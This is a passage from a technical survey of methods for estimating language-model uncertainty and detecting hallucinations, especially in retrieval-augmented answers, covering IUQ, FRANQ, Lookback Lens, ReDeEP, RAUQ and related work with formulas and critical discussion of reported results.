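IUQ turns this into a score. The model splits its answer into claims, writes up to three questions about each claim, and answers every question three times in a separate session. It then estimates what percentage of the new answers contradicts the claim and those before it. The "faithfulness" of a claim is one minus the average contradiction. For the claim about Byrne's profession, the contradictions were 0.5, 1 and 1, which gives 1 − 2.5/3 = 0.17. The answer "He is an architect" received the 0.5 even though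 it agrees with the claim, so the model's judgement is evidently a noisy part of the method.

The full score combines faithfulness with S, the share of samples that support the claim. Low faithfulness in one claim also penalizes later claims, by an amount that shrinks exponentially with distance. As printed, the formula multiplies S by this penalty, so a claim that no sample supports would get zero uncertainty. This is probably a mistake, since the text describes a lack of support as a reason for doubt.

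IUQ defines faithfulness as agreement with the same model's answers when it is asked again, which is nearly the opposite of faithfulness to a source. Suppose a document says that Google was founded in 2001, and a model correctly reports this in a summary. If the model later answers 1998 without the document, the summary's claim would count as unfaithful.

Fan, Duan and Xu tested IUQ on biographies from FActScore and encyclopedic topics from LongFact, using 50 prompts from each. GPT-4o compared every claim with Wikipedia, so the labels show whether claims are true. The table gives average AUROCs for five open models.

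| Method | Biographies | LongFact topics |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum token entropy | 0.638 | 0.543 |
| Claim-Conditioned Probability | 0.651 | 0.533 |
| Share of samples that support the claim | 0.853 | 0.726 |
| IUQ | 0.887 | 0.742 |

Most of the improvement over the token methods comes from comparing samples. Counting how many samples support a claim scores about 0.2 higher than those methods, and IUQ's questioning adds only another 0.02 to 0.03. For GPT-4o, which is not in the table, IUQ did no better on biographies than an older method that uses a graph of claims and samples. IUQ also uses 47 percent more tokens than that method.

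The researchers attribute IUQ's gain to models inventing details to fit what they have already written. To test this, they tried a variant that compares the new answers with the claims that come after the one in question, instead of those before it. AUROC fell in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, as the explanation predicts. But the variant still matched or beat plain counting in every case, so a little under half of IUQ's gain seems to come from asking again, regardless of the order of the claims.

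### Claims as points on a graph

Another approach is to draw a graph that links each sampled response to the claims it contains, then follow the links at random. This random walk reaches claims that many responses contain more often than claims that appear in only one. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SeSE*, define a claim's uncertainty by how hard it is to reach in such a walk, using structural entropy, which measures how much information it takes to describe a random walk on a graph. They argue that claims at the edge of the graph are more likely to be hallucinations, and that the walk captures relationships between claims and responses that counting misses.

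For whole answers, Zhao and colleagues' method also arranges the samples in a hierarchy. A model whose answers about improving a city fall into several groups, all varieties of urban greening, is more certain than one whose groups have nothing in common. Semantic entropy gives both models the same score if their groups are the same size, but structural entropy does not. Zhao and colleagues report better detection than semantic entropy and Kernel Language Entropy across 29 combinations of models and datasets. However, the claim about Wayne's stake sale would also lie at the edge of the Apple graph, so a claim's position is ambiguous in the same way as CLUE's score.

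### Using token and meaning signals together

Semantic entropy is zero when all the sampled answers to a question have the same meaning, even if they are wrong. Token probabilities may still show some uncertainty in these cases. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) reports how often this happens across four models and seven datasets, normally with ten sampled answers per question. Among the questions that the models got wrong, the share for which all the samples had the same meaning ranged from 39 percent on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, to 99 percent on summaries of financial texts.

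This is partly because of how they grouped the answers. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and grouped answers whose embeddings were similar enough. Two paragraph-long summaries that differ in one figure have very similar embeddings, so this method can group them together, whereas a strict entailment test might separate them.

In the single-group cases, token uncertainty was usually higher for wrong answers than for right ones on six of the seven datasets. But between 21 and 56 percent of the wrong answers, depending on the dataset, had lower token uncertainty than the typical right answer, so neither signal is much use for those answers.

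Pawar and colleagues compared 13 scores. The table shows the AUROC of six of them for GPT-5.4, the newest model in the study:

- "Graded" is an entropy computed from the similarities between answers, without forming groups.
- TopK adds the average token entropy over all the samples to the variance of their average log-probabilities.
- CoCoA multiplies the token uncertainty of one answer by its average dissimilarity to the samples.
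- Gated uses semantic entropy if there are several groups, and otherwise a classifier trained on token probabilities.
- Stacked is a classifier trained on both signals for every question.

| Dataset | Semantic entropy | Graded | TopK | CoCoA | Gated | Stacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law questions | 0.507 | 0.538 | 0.721 | 0.580 | 0.611 | 0.714 |
| AmbigQA | 0.623 | 0.629 | 0.630 | 0.670 | 0.649 | 0.629 |
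| Financial summaries | 0.492 | 0.750 | 0.560 | 0.694 | 0.409 | 0.630 |
| HotpotQA, multi-step questions | 0.624 | 0.668 | 0.709 | 0.681 | 0.691 | 0.720 |
| SQuAD, reading comprehension | 0.481 | 0.549 | 0.745 | 0.621 | 0.655 | 0.660 |
| Questions on long documents | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.685 | 0.725 | 0.435 | 0.625 |
| Amounts on handwritten cheques | 0.500 | 0.774 | 0.812 | 0.770 | 0.809 | 0.808 |

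Standard semantic entropy performs close to chance on four of the seven datasets, far below its average of 0.79 in the *Nature* study. The models, questions and grouping method all differ, so it isn't clear which caused the drop. TopK leads on three datasets, even though GPT-5.4's software returned only one candidate per token, which makes the entropy part of TopK's score zero and leaves only the variance between samples.

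No method was best in all 26 usable combinations of model and dataset. Stacked led or tied for the lead in 11 and came within 0.05 of the best method in 20, but it needs labelled examples from the same kind of task. The datasets are small, with at most 200 questions each and only 30 for the long documents. On every dataset, the leading method's confidence interval overlaps that of at least one other method.

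A bank can check only a limited number of warnings, so the team also set a limit on the share of good answers a method could flag by mistake and measured how many bad ones it caught. With a limit of 1 to 3 percent, TopK caught the most on AmbigQA and HotpotQA, Stacked on SQuAD and the finance and law questions, and Gated on the cheques. Raising the limit from 5 to 15 percent substantially increased the number of errors caught on the cheques, SQuAD, and the finance and law questions, but made little difference for the financial summaries or the long documents.

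Answers to the ambiguous questions can differ in meaning and still be correct. A model asked how many people sit on a jury in a criminal trial may correctly answer 6, 7, 12 or 15, depending on the jurisdiction. In the finance and law questions, however, a small difference can make an answer wrong. One wrong answer gave a date as December 15, 2021 instead of 2022. This error barely changes an embedding but can show up in the probability of a single token.

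The financial summaries are the most informative of the seven datasets for faithfulness, because they are the only ones where the judge compared each answer with its source text. The texts describe invented companies with confusingly similar names and figures, so the models could not have learned the facts in training. GPT-5.4's graded score was 0.750, but the best of the 13 methods reached only about 0.52 for GPT-5.1 and Llama 3.3. TopK was the best method for GPT-4.1-mini at 0.61, but its AUROC was 0.31, worse than guessing, when the team generated a new set of summaries with the same model.

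## Does the uncertainty come from the source or from the model's memory?

A model can assign a claim a high probability because the source contains it or because the model learned it in training. If a model writes in a summary that Google was founded in 1998, and assigns the year a probability of 0.95, the year may come from the source, or the source may never mention it. A score computed only with the source in the prompt cannot distinguish the two cases.

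In *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, Ansari and Agrahari (2026) tested how much this matters for four small open models. They first had a model make one unsupported change to a short answer, such as a different date or an extra detail, and matched the altered answers with faithful ones of similar length. Perplexity separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.91. This test is fairly easy because the model usually wouldn't have written the altered detail itself.

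They then gave the models only the top-ranked passage and let them answer freely. In the two worst cases, AUROC fell to 0.285 and 0.200, meaning unsupported answers tended to have lower perplexity than supported ones. Some of these answers filled a gap in the passage from memory. Others declined to answer but repeated unsupported names from the question. Adding a second passage returned AUROC to about 0.75 in both cases. The 0.200 is imprecise because only 7 of the 100 answers were supported, but its whole confidence interval (0.07 to 0.40) lies below chance. On human-labelled answers from RAGTruth, which other models had written, perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.584. All of these results depend on whether the source supported an answer, not whether the answer was true.

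### Scoring the same answer with and without the source

The basic remedy is to run the model over the finished answer twice, once with the source in the prompt and once without it. The tokens stay the same, so only their probabilities change. If p₊ is a token's probability with the source and p₋ its probability without it, the comparison is:

log-ratio = log₂(p₊ / p₋)

This formula comes from pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two things occur together with how often they would by chance. For a source s and a token y, it is log [p(s, y) / (p(s) · p(y))]. Since p(s, y) = p(s) · p(y | s), the p(s) cancels, leaving log [p(y | s) / p(y)]. In a language model, both remaining probabilities also depend on the question and the answer so far. The log-ratios of a claim's tokens add up to the log-ratio of the whole claim.

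Here are some invented probabilities for the Google example:

| Token in the answer | What the source gives as the year | p₊ | p₋ | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 2001 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 6.3 |
| 1998 | 2001 | 0.15 | 0.90 | −2.6 |
| 1998 | nothing | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 1998 | 1998 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

The model almost certainly took "2001" from the source, and the source clearly counts against "1998" in the second row. But the last two rows look nearly the same, even though the claim is unsupported in one and faithful in the other. The log-ratio measures how much the source changed the model's prediction, not quite whether the source supports the claim. It should work best for facts the model could not have known, such as the contents of a private report.

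Another difficulty is that tokens in a long answer can depend on the source indirectly, through earlier tokens. If an answer says that Google began in 2001 and then mentions 2001 again, the second "2001" is likely even without the source, because the first is already in the text, so its log-ratio is close to zero. *CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a related method that compares the model's internal states, instead of its probabilities, with and without the source. For each token, the method computes how much the source changes the internal state, then subtracts the change already present in the earlier answer tokens that the token draws on. A trained classifier uses both the full change and the remainder, so it can recognise tokens that depend on the source indirectly.

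### Using the comparison while the model writes

The same comparison can also influence which token the model writes next. Van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022) applied it to systems that write one-sentence summaries of BBC articles in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*. They suspected that an uncertain summariser falls back on phrases common in its training data. Using the human labels from Maynez and colleagues, they found that the better of their two systems had an average entropy of 3.12 at the first token of an unsupported stretch and 2.39 at supported tokens.

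Their method therefore penalises generic tokens only when entropy H reaches a threshold τ:

score = log p₊ − λ · log p₋ if H ≥ τ, and log p₊ otherwise

Here p₋ comes from a separate language model that does not see the article, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Penalising every token lowered the summaries' word overlap with reference summaries by about 3 percent, while penalising only selected tokens lowered it by about 1 percent. The effect on faithfulness was small. For the better system, the score on one automatic check of support rose from 0.126 to 0.128, and the score on another fell from 0.232 to 0.227.

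Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, brought the idea to general language models as context-aware decoding. At every step, the software multiplies each token's probability by a power of the ratio and rescales the results to add up to 1:

new probability ∝ p₊ · (p₊ / p₋)^α

Setting α to 0 changes nothing. In the paper's example, the source says that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but LLaMA answers "Two" when asked how many times Argentina has won. Suppose the model gives "Two" a probability of 0.5 and "Three" 0.4 with the source, and 0.8 and 0.1 without it. If we treat all other tokens as one outcome with a probability of 0.1 in both runs, setting α to 1 raises "Three" to 0.80 and lowers "Two" to 0.16.

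Shi and colleagues tested this on questions paired with documents in which a random name replaced the correct one. LLaMA-30B gave the replacement name 9.6 percent of the time with ordinary decoding and 37.7 percent with context-aware decoding. The test's correct answers are false in the real world, so it measures only faithfulness. The larger FLAN-T5 model, which was trained to follow instructions, improved much less, from 73.0 to 77.1 percent. On unaltered documents, context-aware decoding lowered that model's accuracy from 85.5 to 82.5 percent.

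*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that dividing by a very small probability can also give a nonsensical token a high score. Suppose such a token has a probability of 0.001 with the source and 0.0000001 without it. With α at 1, its score before rescaling is 0.001 × 10,000 = 10, while a sensible token with a probability of 0.9 in both runs scores only 0.9. A plausibility constraint prevents this by excluding tokens that have a low probability even with the source. A detector that uses the log-ratio has a similar weakness, since a token that was improbable both times can still have a large ratio.

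### When a passage confirms what the model already knows

The case in the table's last row, where the source repeats something the model remembers, seems to be common. In *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, Yeh and Li (2026) studied Gemma 3, Llama 4 and Qwen3-Next on four sets of questions. Relevant passages changed the models' internal states surprisingly little, and Yeh and Li conclude that such passages mostly confirm what the models already know.

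They also compared the average log-probability of answers with and without relevant passages, using only questions that a model answered correctly both ways. The passages raised the average significantly in 7 of the 12 combinations of model and question set. The increase was clear for all three models on TriviaQA and on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require several steps. On Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into Google, no model showed a significant increase, and the average fell for two of them. So adding a relevant passage does not reliably make a correct answer more probable. The comparison leaves out questions that the model could answer only with the passage, where we expect a larger effect.

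Irrelevant passages can have a much bigger effect, because they change whether the model answers. On TriviaQA questions that Gemma 3 27B could answer from memory, the instruction-tuned version declined to answer 98 percent of the time when the prompt contained a random passage, compared with 4 percent for the base version.

### Five rules for adding a passage

*Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) proposes five axioms for how adding a passage should change a model's uncertainty. Its main example is the question "What is the name of Manchester United's stadium?", whose correct answer is Old Trafford.

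1. **The answer stays the same and the passage supports it.** The model says "Old Trafford" both times, and the passage agrees. Uncertainty should fall.
2. **The answer stays the same and the passage contradicts it.** The model says "Wembley" both times, although the passage names Old Trafford. Uncertainty should rise.
3. **The answer changes to one the passage supports.** The model switches from "Wembley" to "Old Trafford". The new answer should have lower uncertainty than the old one.
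4. **The answer changes to one the passage contradicts.** The model switches from "Old Trafford" to "Wembley", although the passage names Old Trafford. The new answer should have higher uncertainty.
5. **The answer stays the same and the passage is irrelevant.** The model says "Old Trafford" both times, and the passage is about something else. Uncertainty should stay about the same.

For their axioms, Soudani and colleagues have to assume that the passage is true and does not contradict itself, because they treat uncertainty as a sign of whether an answer is correct. If a passage wrongly named Wembley, a method that followed the axioms would assign lower uncertainty to a false answer. That would be a failure when checking facts but not when checking faithfulness, because the first four axioms depend only on what the passage supports or contradicts.

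The team tested seven uncertainty scores with the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, using 3,000 questions from each of three datasets. Almost any passage made the models look more certain. On PopQA, adding an irrelevant passage to Mistral's prompt lowered one score, which measures how much its sampled answers differ, from 0.48 to 0.05. A passage with the correct answer lowered it only slightly more, to 0.03.

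The scores therefore worked well when uncertainty should fall and badly when it should rise. After an ordinary search on PopQA, Llama 2's average semantic entropy fell from 4.10 to 3.38 when it kept a wrong answer, and from 4.19 to 3.41 when it switched from a right answer to a wrong one. (This version of semantic entropy gives larger numbers than the earlier examples.) When the passages were irrelevant and the answer didn't change, most of Llama 2's scores rose slightly, although they should have stayed the same. No method satisfied all five axioms.

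Their correction multiplies the uncertainty by a number that depends on the two answers and the passage:

corrected uncertainty = (k₄ − k₁·E − k₂·R₁ − k₃·R₂) × uncertainty

E measures whether the answers given with and without the passage mean the same thing. R₁ measures how well the passage supports the answer given without it, and R₂ how well it supports the answer given with it. All three run from 0 to 1. The team tried three ways of computing R: an entailment model, the trained checker MiniCheck, and the share of answer tokens for which the model's predictions change by more than a threshold when it is given the passage. The third is a form of the with-and-without comparison. The table shows, for each version of R, the AUROC of semantic entropy in predicting whether Llama 2's answers were correct.

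| How the correction measures support | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.675 | 0.734 | 0.638 |
| With-and-without comparison | 0.671 | 0.727 | 0.626 |
| Entailment model | 0.698 | 0.747 | 0.679 |
| MiniCheck | 0.759 | 0.798 | 0.725 |

MiniCheck improved AUROC by 0.06 to 0.09, while the with-and-without comparison lowered it slightly. The comparison improved some of the other scores, but by at most 0.04. In the MiniCheck version, k₃ is 0.90 and k₁ and k₂ are both 0.05, so most of the gain comes from checking directly whether the passage supports the final answer.

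Soudani and colleagues argue that AUROC rises because more cases satisfy the axioms. More cases do satisfy some of the axioms, but not the second. On Natural Questions, the share of unchanged wrong answers whose semantic entropy rose as it should went from 34 to 33 percent with MiniCheck, even though AUROC improved. The formula makes this hard to fix, because with k₄ at 1.20 the correction can raise the uncertainty of an unchanged answer by at most 15 percent. For the wrong answers on PopQA, that would raise the average from 3.38 to 3.89, which is below the 4.10 the model had without the passage.

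### FRANQ: a separate estimate for each case

FRANQ, the detector from Fadeeva and colleagues, uses an estimate of faithfulness to predict whether a claim is true. It treats a claim that comes from the passages differently from one that comes from memory, and combines the two cases with a standard rule of probability:

P(true) = P(faithful) · P(true | faithful) + (1 − P(faithful)) · P(true | unfaithful)

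Each of the three quantities on the right needs its own estimator. AlignScore estimates whether the passages support the claim. For a supported claim in a long answer, FRANQ uses the claim's probability with the passages in the prompt. This may catch cases where the model picked the wrong name from a passage. For an unsupported claim, it removes the passages and computes the probability again:

p(c | x) = product of p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) over the tokens of the claim

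This is p₋ from the earlier comparison, applied to a whole claim. FRANQ uses it by itself to measure how strong the model's memory of the claim is.

For short answers, Fadeeva and colleagues replace the first of these probabilities with semantic entropy and the second with a related score that estimates how many different meanings the sampled answers contain. They chose these estimators because they performed well.

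Raw scores like these have different scales and are not probabilities of truth. FRANQ converts them to probabilities with isotonic regression, which fits a step function f to labelled claims. f never decreases as the score rises, and it minimises the sum of (f(score) − label)², where the label is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. The main version fits one function to faithful claims and another to unfaithful ones.

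Suppose an answer says that Google's headquarters are in California, but the source does not mention their location. AlignScore gives the claim a 0.1 chance of being faithful. If the calibrated probability that the claim is true is 0.95 when it is faithful and 0.90 when it is unfaithful, then P(true) = 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.905. FRANQ would accept the claim because the model's memory strongly supports it. That is the right result for a fact-checker, but someone looking for unsupported claims would want a warning. FRANQ's results do not show how well it finds such claims.

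#### Results on long and short answers

FRANQ was tested on long answers to 76 questions. Of these, 44 were the RAGTruth questions that had produced the most hallucinated claims, and GPT-4 wrote the other 32, on technical subjects. The prompt told the models to take half of their claims from the passages and half from their own knowledge. The test therefore includes many claims of both kinds, but it differs from most RAG systems, where models are told to rely on the passages. GPT-4o with web search labelled the claims, and people reviewed those it had marked as false or unverifiable.

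The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for finding false claims. The last column shows the best method outside the FRANQ family.

| Model | FRANQ, main version | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.140 | 0.124 (a classifier trained on many uncertainty scores) |
| Falcon 3B | 0.173 | 0.162 (Claim-Conditioned Probability) |
| Llama 8B | 0.081 | 0.102 (maximum token entropy) |
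| Gemma 4B | 0.090 | 0.112 (probability without the passages) |

FRANQ leads for two models and trails for the other two, although a variant with a single calibration for all claims reached 0.150 for Gemma. An area of 0.14 means that, on average, only about one in seven of the claims ranked at or above a false claim is false. All the areas are low, partly because false claims are rare. The weakest methods scored about 0.05, which suggests that roughly one claim in twenty was false for most of the models.

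Short answers gave much higher areas, because more of them were wrong. Averaged over four sets of 1,000 questions, FRANQ's main version had the highest area for all four models tested (0.496 to 0.711), but it led the best other method by only 0.002 to 0.022. The lead depended on calibration. Without it, FRANQ scored 0.553 for Llama 3B, below plain semantic entropy at 0.613. AlignScore alone scored 0.415, so whether the passages supported an answer was a poor guide to whether it was true.

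#### Irrelevant and false passages

Fadeeva and colleagues also damaged the passages for Llama 3B in two ways. When they replaced half of the passages with unrelated ones, FRANQ scored 0.695 and the best other method scored 0.687. When they instead had GPT-4o insert plausible errors, such as a wrong date or place, into half of the original passages, FRANQ scored 0.813, as did a classifier trained on FRANQ's three inputs, while AlignScore scored 0.659.

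When the passages are false, a faithful answer may well be wrong. The team found that the best estimator for faithful answers was then the answer's probability without them, because it shows whether the model's memory matches the passages. This is a sensible check for truth, but it requires knowing that the passages may be unreliable. It would be the wrong check for faithfulness, since an answer that correctly reports a false passage would look suspicious.

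The extra run without the passages takes most of FRANQ's additional time. On short questions, FRANQ added 1.7 seconds to the 2.2 seconds that Llama 3B needed to write an answer.

### Searches with several steps

Some systems search repeatedly. The model writes a query, reads the passages, reasons about them and then searches again, so an error may start with a badly worded query, an irrelevant passage or a mistake in reasoning. Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning*, test how easily the answer changes when something goes differently along the way. Their method, R²C, first records the system's most likely path to an answer. It then makes one of three changes:

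- It rewords a search query at a random step, which may bring back different passages.
- It adds a thought at a random step that dismisses the earlier passages as unhelpful, followed by a new search.
- It asks the model to check the final answer against the question and the retrieved passages, and to continue searching if the answer fails.

The system continues from the change until it reaches a new answer. It does this ten times, and the confidence score is the share of new answers that match the original. If the original answer to a basketball question was "Orlando Magic" and seven of the ten altered runs gave the same answer, the confidence would be 0.7.

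Across five search systems and three sets of questions, R²C had an average AUROC of 0.820. Asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.767, restarting the path at random points without the three changes scored 0.765, and semantic entropy scored 0.575. R²C also needed less computation. With three altered runs and about 700 generated tokens, it performed about as well as the other methods that rerun the search, which used ten runs and 1,700 tokens. The team attributes this efficiency to variety, since ten altered runs retrieved about 25 different documents, compared with 16 for ordinary restarts.

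The team behind R²C calls its score a measure of total uncertainty. The score responds to errors from the query, the passages and the reasoning, but a confidence of 0.3 does not show which was at fault. Comparing the runs by type of change might help identify the source, but the team reports only how well each type detects wrong answers. The team also grades each answer by exact match with a reference answer, so an answer that the model remembers, but that no retrieved passage contains, can receive full confidence and still count as correct.

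## What do attention and hidden states add?

Anyone who runs an open model can record its token probabilities and the computation that leads up to them. Each token has a hidden state, a list of numbers that the transformer's layers add to in turn. Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network. An attention head gives each earlier token a weight, the weights add up to 1, and tokens with larger weights contribute more. The feed-forward network then works on each token separately, and researchers think these networks hold much of the model's memory. Information from the source can reach the answer only through attention, so attention may show whether the model was using the source when it wrote a claim.

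### Measuring how much the model draws on the source

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, compute a ratio for every attention head each time the model writes a token:

lookback ratio = A(source) / (A(source) + A(answer))

A(source) is the head's average weight per token of the prompt, and A(answer) is its average weight per token of the answer so far. Suppose a head puts 0.6 of its attention on a 300-token source and 0.4 on the 100 tokens already written. The averages are 0.002 and 0.004, so the ratio is 0.002 / (0.002 + 0.004), or about 0.33. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 heads, so each token has 1,024 ratios. The method averages each head's ratio over a stretch of text, and a simple classifier uses these averages to predict whether the source supports that stretch.

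The team trained the Lookback Lens on Llama 2's own summaries and answers, with labels from GPT-4o. On stretches that GPT-4o had already marked out, the version trained on question answering reached an AUROC of 0.85 on summaries, and the version trained on summaries reached 0.82 on question answering. Classifiers that read a late hidden state did about equally well (0.84 and 0.85). In practice nobody marks the stretches in advance, so the team also tested windows of eight tokens. On these windows, the Lookback Lens scored only 0.66 on a task it had not been trained on. The hidden-state classifiers fell further, from at least 0.95 on the task they had been trained on to below 0.60 on the other.

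The ratio can also help choose text as the model writes. When the software drew eight candidate continuations at a time and kept the best-scoring one, GPT-4o judged 58.6 percent of the one-sentence news summaries correct, up from 49.0 percent.

Attention to the source doesn't guarantee that the model reports it correctly. A head can put most of its weight on "reportedly carcinogenic" and the model can still leave out "reportedly". Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, found that this kind of failure is more common than neglect: the heads usually retrieve the right part of the source, but the model loses the information later in the computation. Their detector therefore compares what the heads retrieve with what the model writes. It uses two scores for each token:

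- **Context score.** For each head that tends to copy text, take the tenth of the source tokens with the most attention, average their final hidden states, and compute how similar the result is to the hidden state of the new token.
- **Memory score.** Convert the hidden state into next-token probabilities just before and just after a feed-forward network, and measure how far apart the two sets are. A large change suggests that the network has added something from memory.

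The detector weights the memory scores from certain late layers and the context scores by fitted coefficients, then subtracts the context total from the memory total. In Llama 2 7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 heads had a higher average context score on supported responses than on unsupported ones. Sun and colleagues also disturbed the copying heads and amplified the late feed-forward networks. Both changes lowered the probability of supported responses more than the same changes to other heads and networks did. This is evidence that the components matter for faithful answers, though the experiment did not show that they produced any particular unsupported claim.

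On RAGTruth's human labels of support, the better of two ReDeEP versions scored 0.75 for Llama 2 7B, 0.82 for Llama 2 13B and 0.75 for Llama 3 8B. Perplexity scored 0.51 for Llama 2 7B and 0.62 for Llama 3 8B. The comparison for the 13B model is less reliable because the paper's table repeats several of the 7B model's baseline results in the 13B rows, probably by mistake.

### Mixing attention with token probability

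*Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025) starts from a different pattern, a drop in attention to the preceding token when the model gets something wrong. Asked what Henry VIII holds in a portrait, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly mentioned a falcon. One attention head in the 29th layer gave a high weight to the immediately preceding token throughout the answer, except at "falcon", where the weight dropped sharply. The researchers found similar heads in every model they tested. They suggest that a model attends less to the previous token when it is relying on general expectations about what usually comes next.

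Their method, RAUQ, selects the head in each layer with the highest average weight on the previous token. It then computes a confidence c for every token:

c₁ = p₁, and cᵢ = α · pᵢ + (1 − α) · aᵢ · cᵢ₋₁

Here pᵢ is the token's probability, aᵢ is the selected head's weight on the previous token, and α sets the balance between them. Because each confidence depends on the one before, doubt about an early token carries over to later ones. Suppose the first token has a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.6, with α at 0.2. If the head's weight on the first token is 0.8, the second token's confidence is 0.12 + 0.58 = 0.70. If the weight drops to 0.1, it is 0.19. A layer's uncertainty is the average negative logarithm of the confidences, and the final score is the highest uncertainty in the middle third of the layers.

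The team set α to 0.2 for base models and 0.9 for instruction-tuned models. For the instruction-tuned models, it also replaced the probability with a confidence based on entropy. With α at 0.9 and the numbers above, the same drop in attention would lower the confidence only from 0.61 to 0.55. Attention therefore plays a small part in the score for instruction-tuned models, which are the ones people mostly use.

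RAUQ adds 0.3 percent to the time needed to write an answer, compared with 450 percent for semantic entropy. Vazhentsev and colleagues evaluated it mainly by how much discarding the most uncertain answers improves average quality, on a scale where 0 is no better than discarding at random and 1 is ideal. Across 12 datasets, RAUQ averaged 0.41 for Llama 3.1 8B. An older attention score averaged 0.14 even when restricted to the selected heads, so attention without probabilities is a weak signal. They mostly measured quality by comparing answers with reference answers, so the results reflect correctness more than support from a source.

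#### Averaging attention over the input

Hajji and colleagues replaced the weight on the previous token with the average weight on all m tokens of the input:

aₜ = (1/m) · (sum of the weights on input tokens 1 to m)

The idea is that low attention to the input suggests the model is writing from memory. They tested this and several other variants on six open instruction-tuned models with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Mistral 7B, Mistral Nemo, Falcon, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5. For errors of memory, they used questions about Wikipedia and about things that don't exist. For errors against the source, they used passages that lack the answer, contradict common knowledge, or contradict themselves.

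Semantic entropy was the best method for detecting errors of memory but generally failed to detect errors against the source. When a passage was faulty, the sampled answers tended to agree. The table gives the scores for Qwen 2.5 7B on self-contradictory passages.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.469 |
| Perplexity | 0.504 |
| RAUQ | 0.709 |
| RAUQ, average attention over the input | 0.722 |

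Attention to the input improved on the original RAUQ by only 0.013. The gain over perplexity was larger, but some of it may come from the length of the answers and not from attention. Attention weights add up to 1, so their average over a 200-token input can't exceed 0.005. The attention term then almost disappears, and the score is close to the logarithm of perplexity plus (1 − 1/T) · ln(1/α), which grows with the number of tokens in the answer, T. Hajji and colleagues also chose α to maximise AUROC on these same benchmarks, which inflates the results of all the RAUQ variants.

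With all datasets combined, the gap is much smaller. Semantic entropy scored between 0.746 and 0.797 for the six models, and the original RAUQ between 0.768 and 0.800. Combining datasets makes the task easier, since a method can raise its score by distinguishing one kind of question from another. Mistral 7B, for example, had higher uncertainty on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, but its scores were much less useful for separating good and bad responses among the unanswerable questions.

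### Why a well-grounded answer can look uncertain

*INTRYGUE* (Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial explanation for entropy's poor results when a source is in the prompt. It involves induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier text. If the source contains "Old Trafford" and the model has just written "Old", an induction head attends to "Trafford" and makes it more likely to come next.

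The team first tested whether these heads help the model answer. They took correct answers from CoQA, a set of questions about passages, during which the heads were active, and replaced the output of the five strongest heads with its average over other text. This made the correct answers less probable and raised entropy, both by more than doing the same to five random heads. Induction heads therefore normally lower entropy on well-grounded answers.

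The same heads also seem to activate entropy neurons, a small group of units in the last feed-forward network. These units barely change which token is most likely, but they make the hidden state larger. The model then rescales the hidden state to a standard size, which shrinks the differences between token scores and flattens the probabilities, much as a higher temperature does. In experiments, disabling induction heads usually reduced the activity of the entropy neurons, while disabling random heads had almost no effect. Disabling 30 entropy neurons lowered entropy, but disabling 50 random neurons in the same layer did not.

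So copying from the source has effects that both lower and raise entropy. Disabling the heads raised entropy overall, so the lowering effect must be stronger in those answers. The entropy neurons can make a grounded answer look less certain than it otherwise would, but they don't by themselves explain why some unsupported answers look more certain than supported ones.

The correction multiplies entropy by a measure of how idle the induction heads are:

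INTRYGUE = f(s₁, …, sₖ) · g(e₁, …, eₙ)

The e values are the entropies of the answer's n tokens. Each s value describes one of the k strongest induction heads, and is high when the head gives most of its attention to a single token, often a comma or bracket, as heads tend to do when there is nothing to copy. For long answers, f is the minimum of the s values and g is the maximum of the e values. For short answers, both are means. Suppose two summaries each have a maximum entropy of 2 bits. If f is 0.2 for the first and 0.8 for the second, their scores are 0.4 and 1.6, so only the second looks suspicious.

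### A part of the hidden state that hardly affects the output

In October 2026 the same group described a measure of reliance on the source that doesn't need attention weights. A model multiplies its last hidden state by a large table of numbers, the unembedding matrix, to get a score for every token. Some directions in the hidden state have almost no effect on these scores. Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, call the 5 percent of directions with the least effect the "dark space", a term from earlier work, and show that models use it to process the source.

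In one experiment, the researchers gave models a passage with a false fact and compared the probability of the passage's answer with that of the true one. Qwen3-8B gave the passage's answer the higher probability 88 percent of the time. Shuffling the dark part of the hidden states between token positions in four middle layers lowered this to 22 percent. Shuffling a different set of directions, matched for overall damage to the model's predictions, lowered it only to 81 percent. On yes/no questions with no passage, accuracy stayed at 93 percent or more after the dark shuffle but fell to about 80 percent after the other one. This is unusually direct evidence that reading a source and recalling a fact depend on different parts of the computation. The effect was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, where the dark shuffle reduced how often the passage's answer was more probable from 83 to 65 percent.

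Their measure is the dark part's share of the hidden state's length:

dark ratio = ‖dark part of h‖ / ‖h‖

A detector named DarkLens subtracts this ratio from ReDeEP's memory score, weighting each. In most tests, the ratio alone did nearly as well as the combination.

The table shows AUROC on two parts of RAGTruth, so the scores measure how well each method detects whether the source supports an answer. The first row comes from the later paper and the rest from the INTRYGUE paper.

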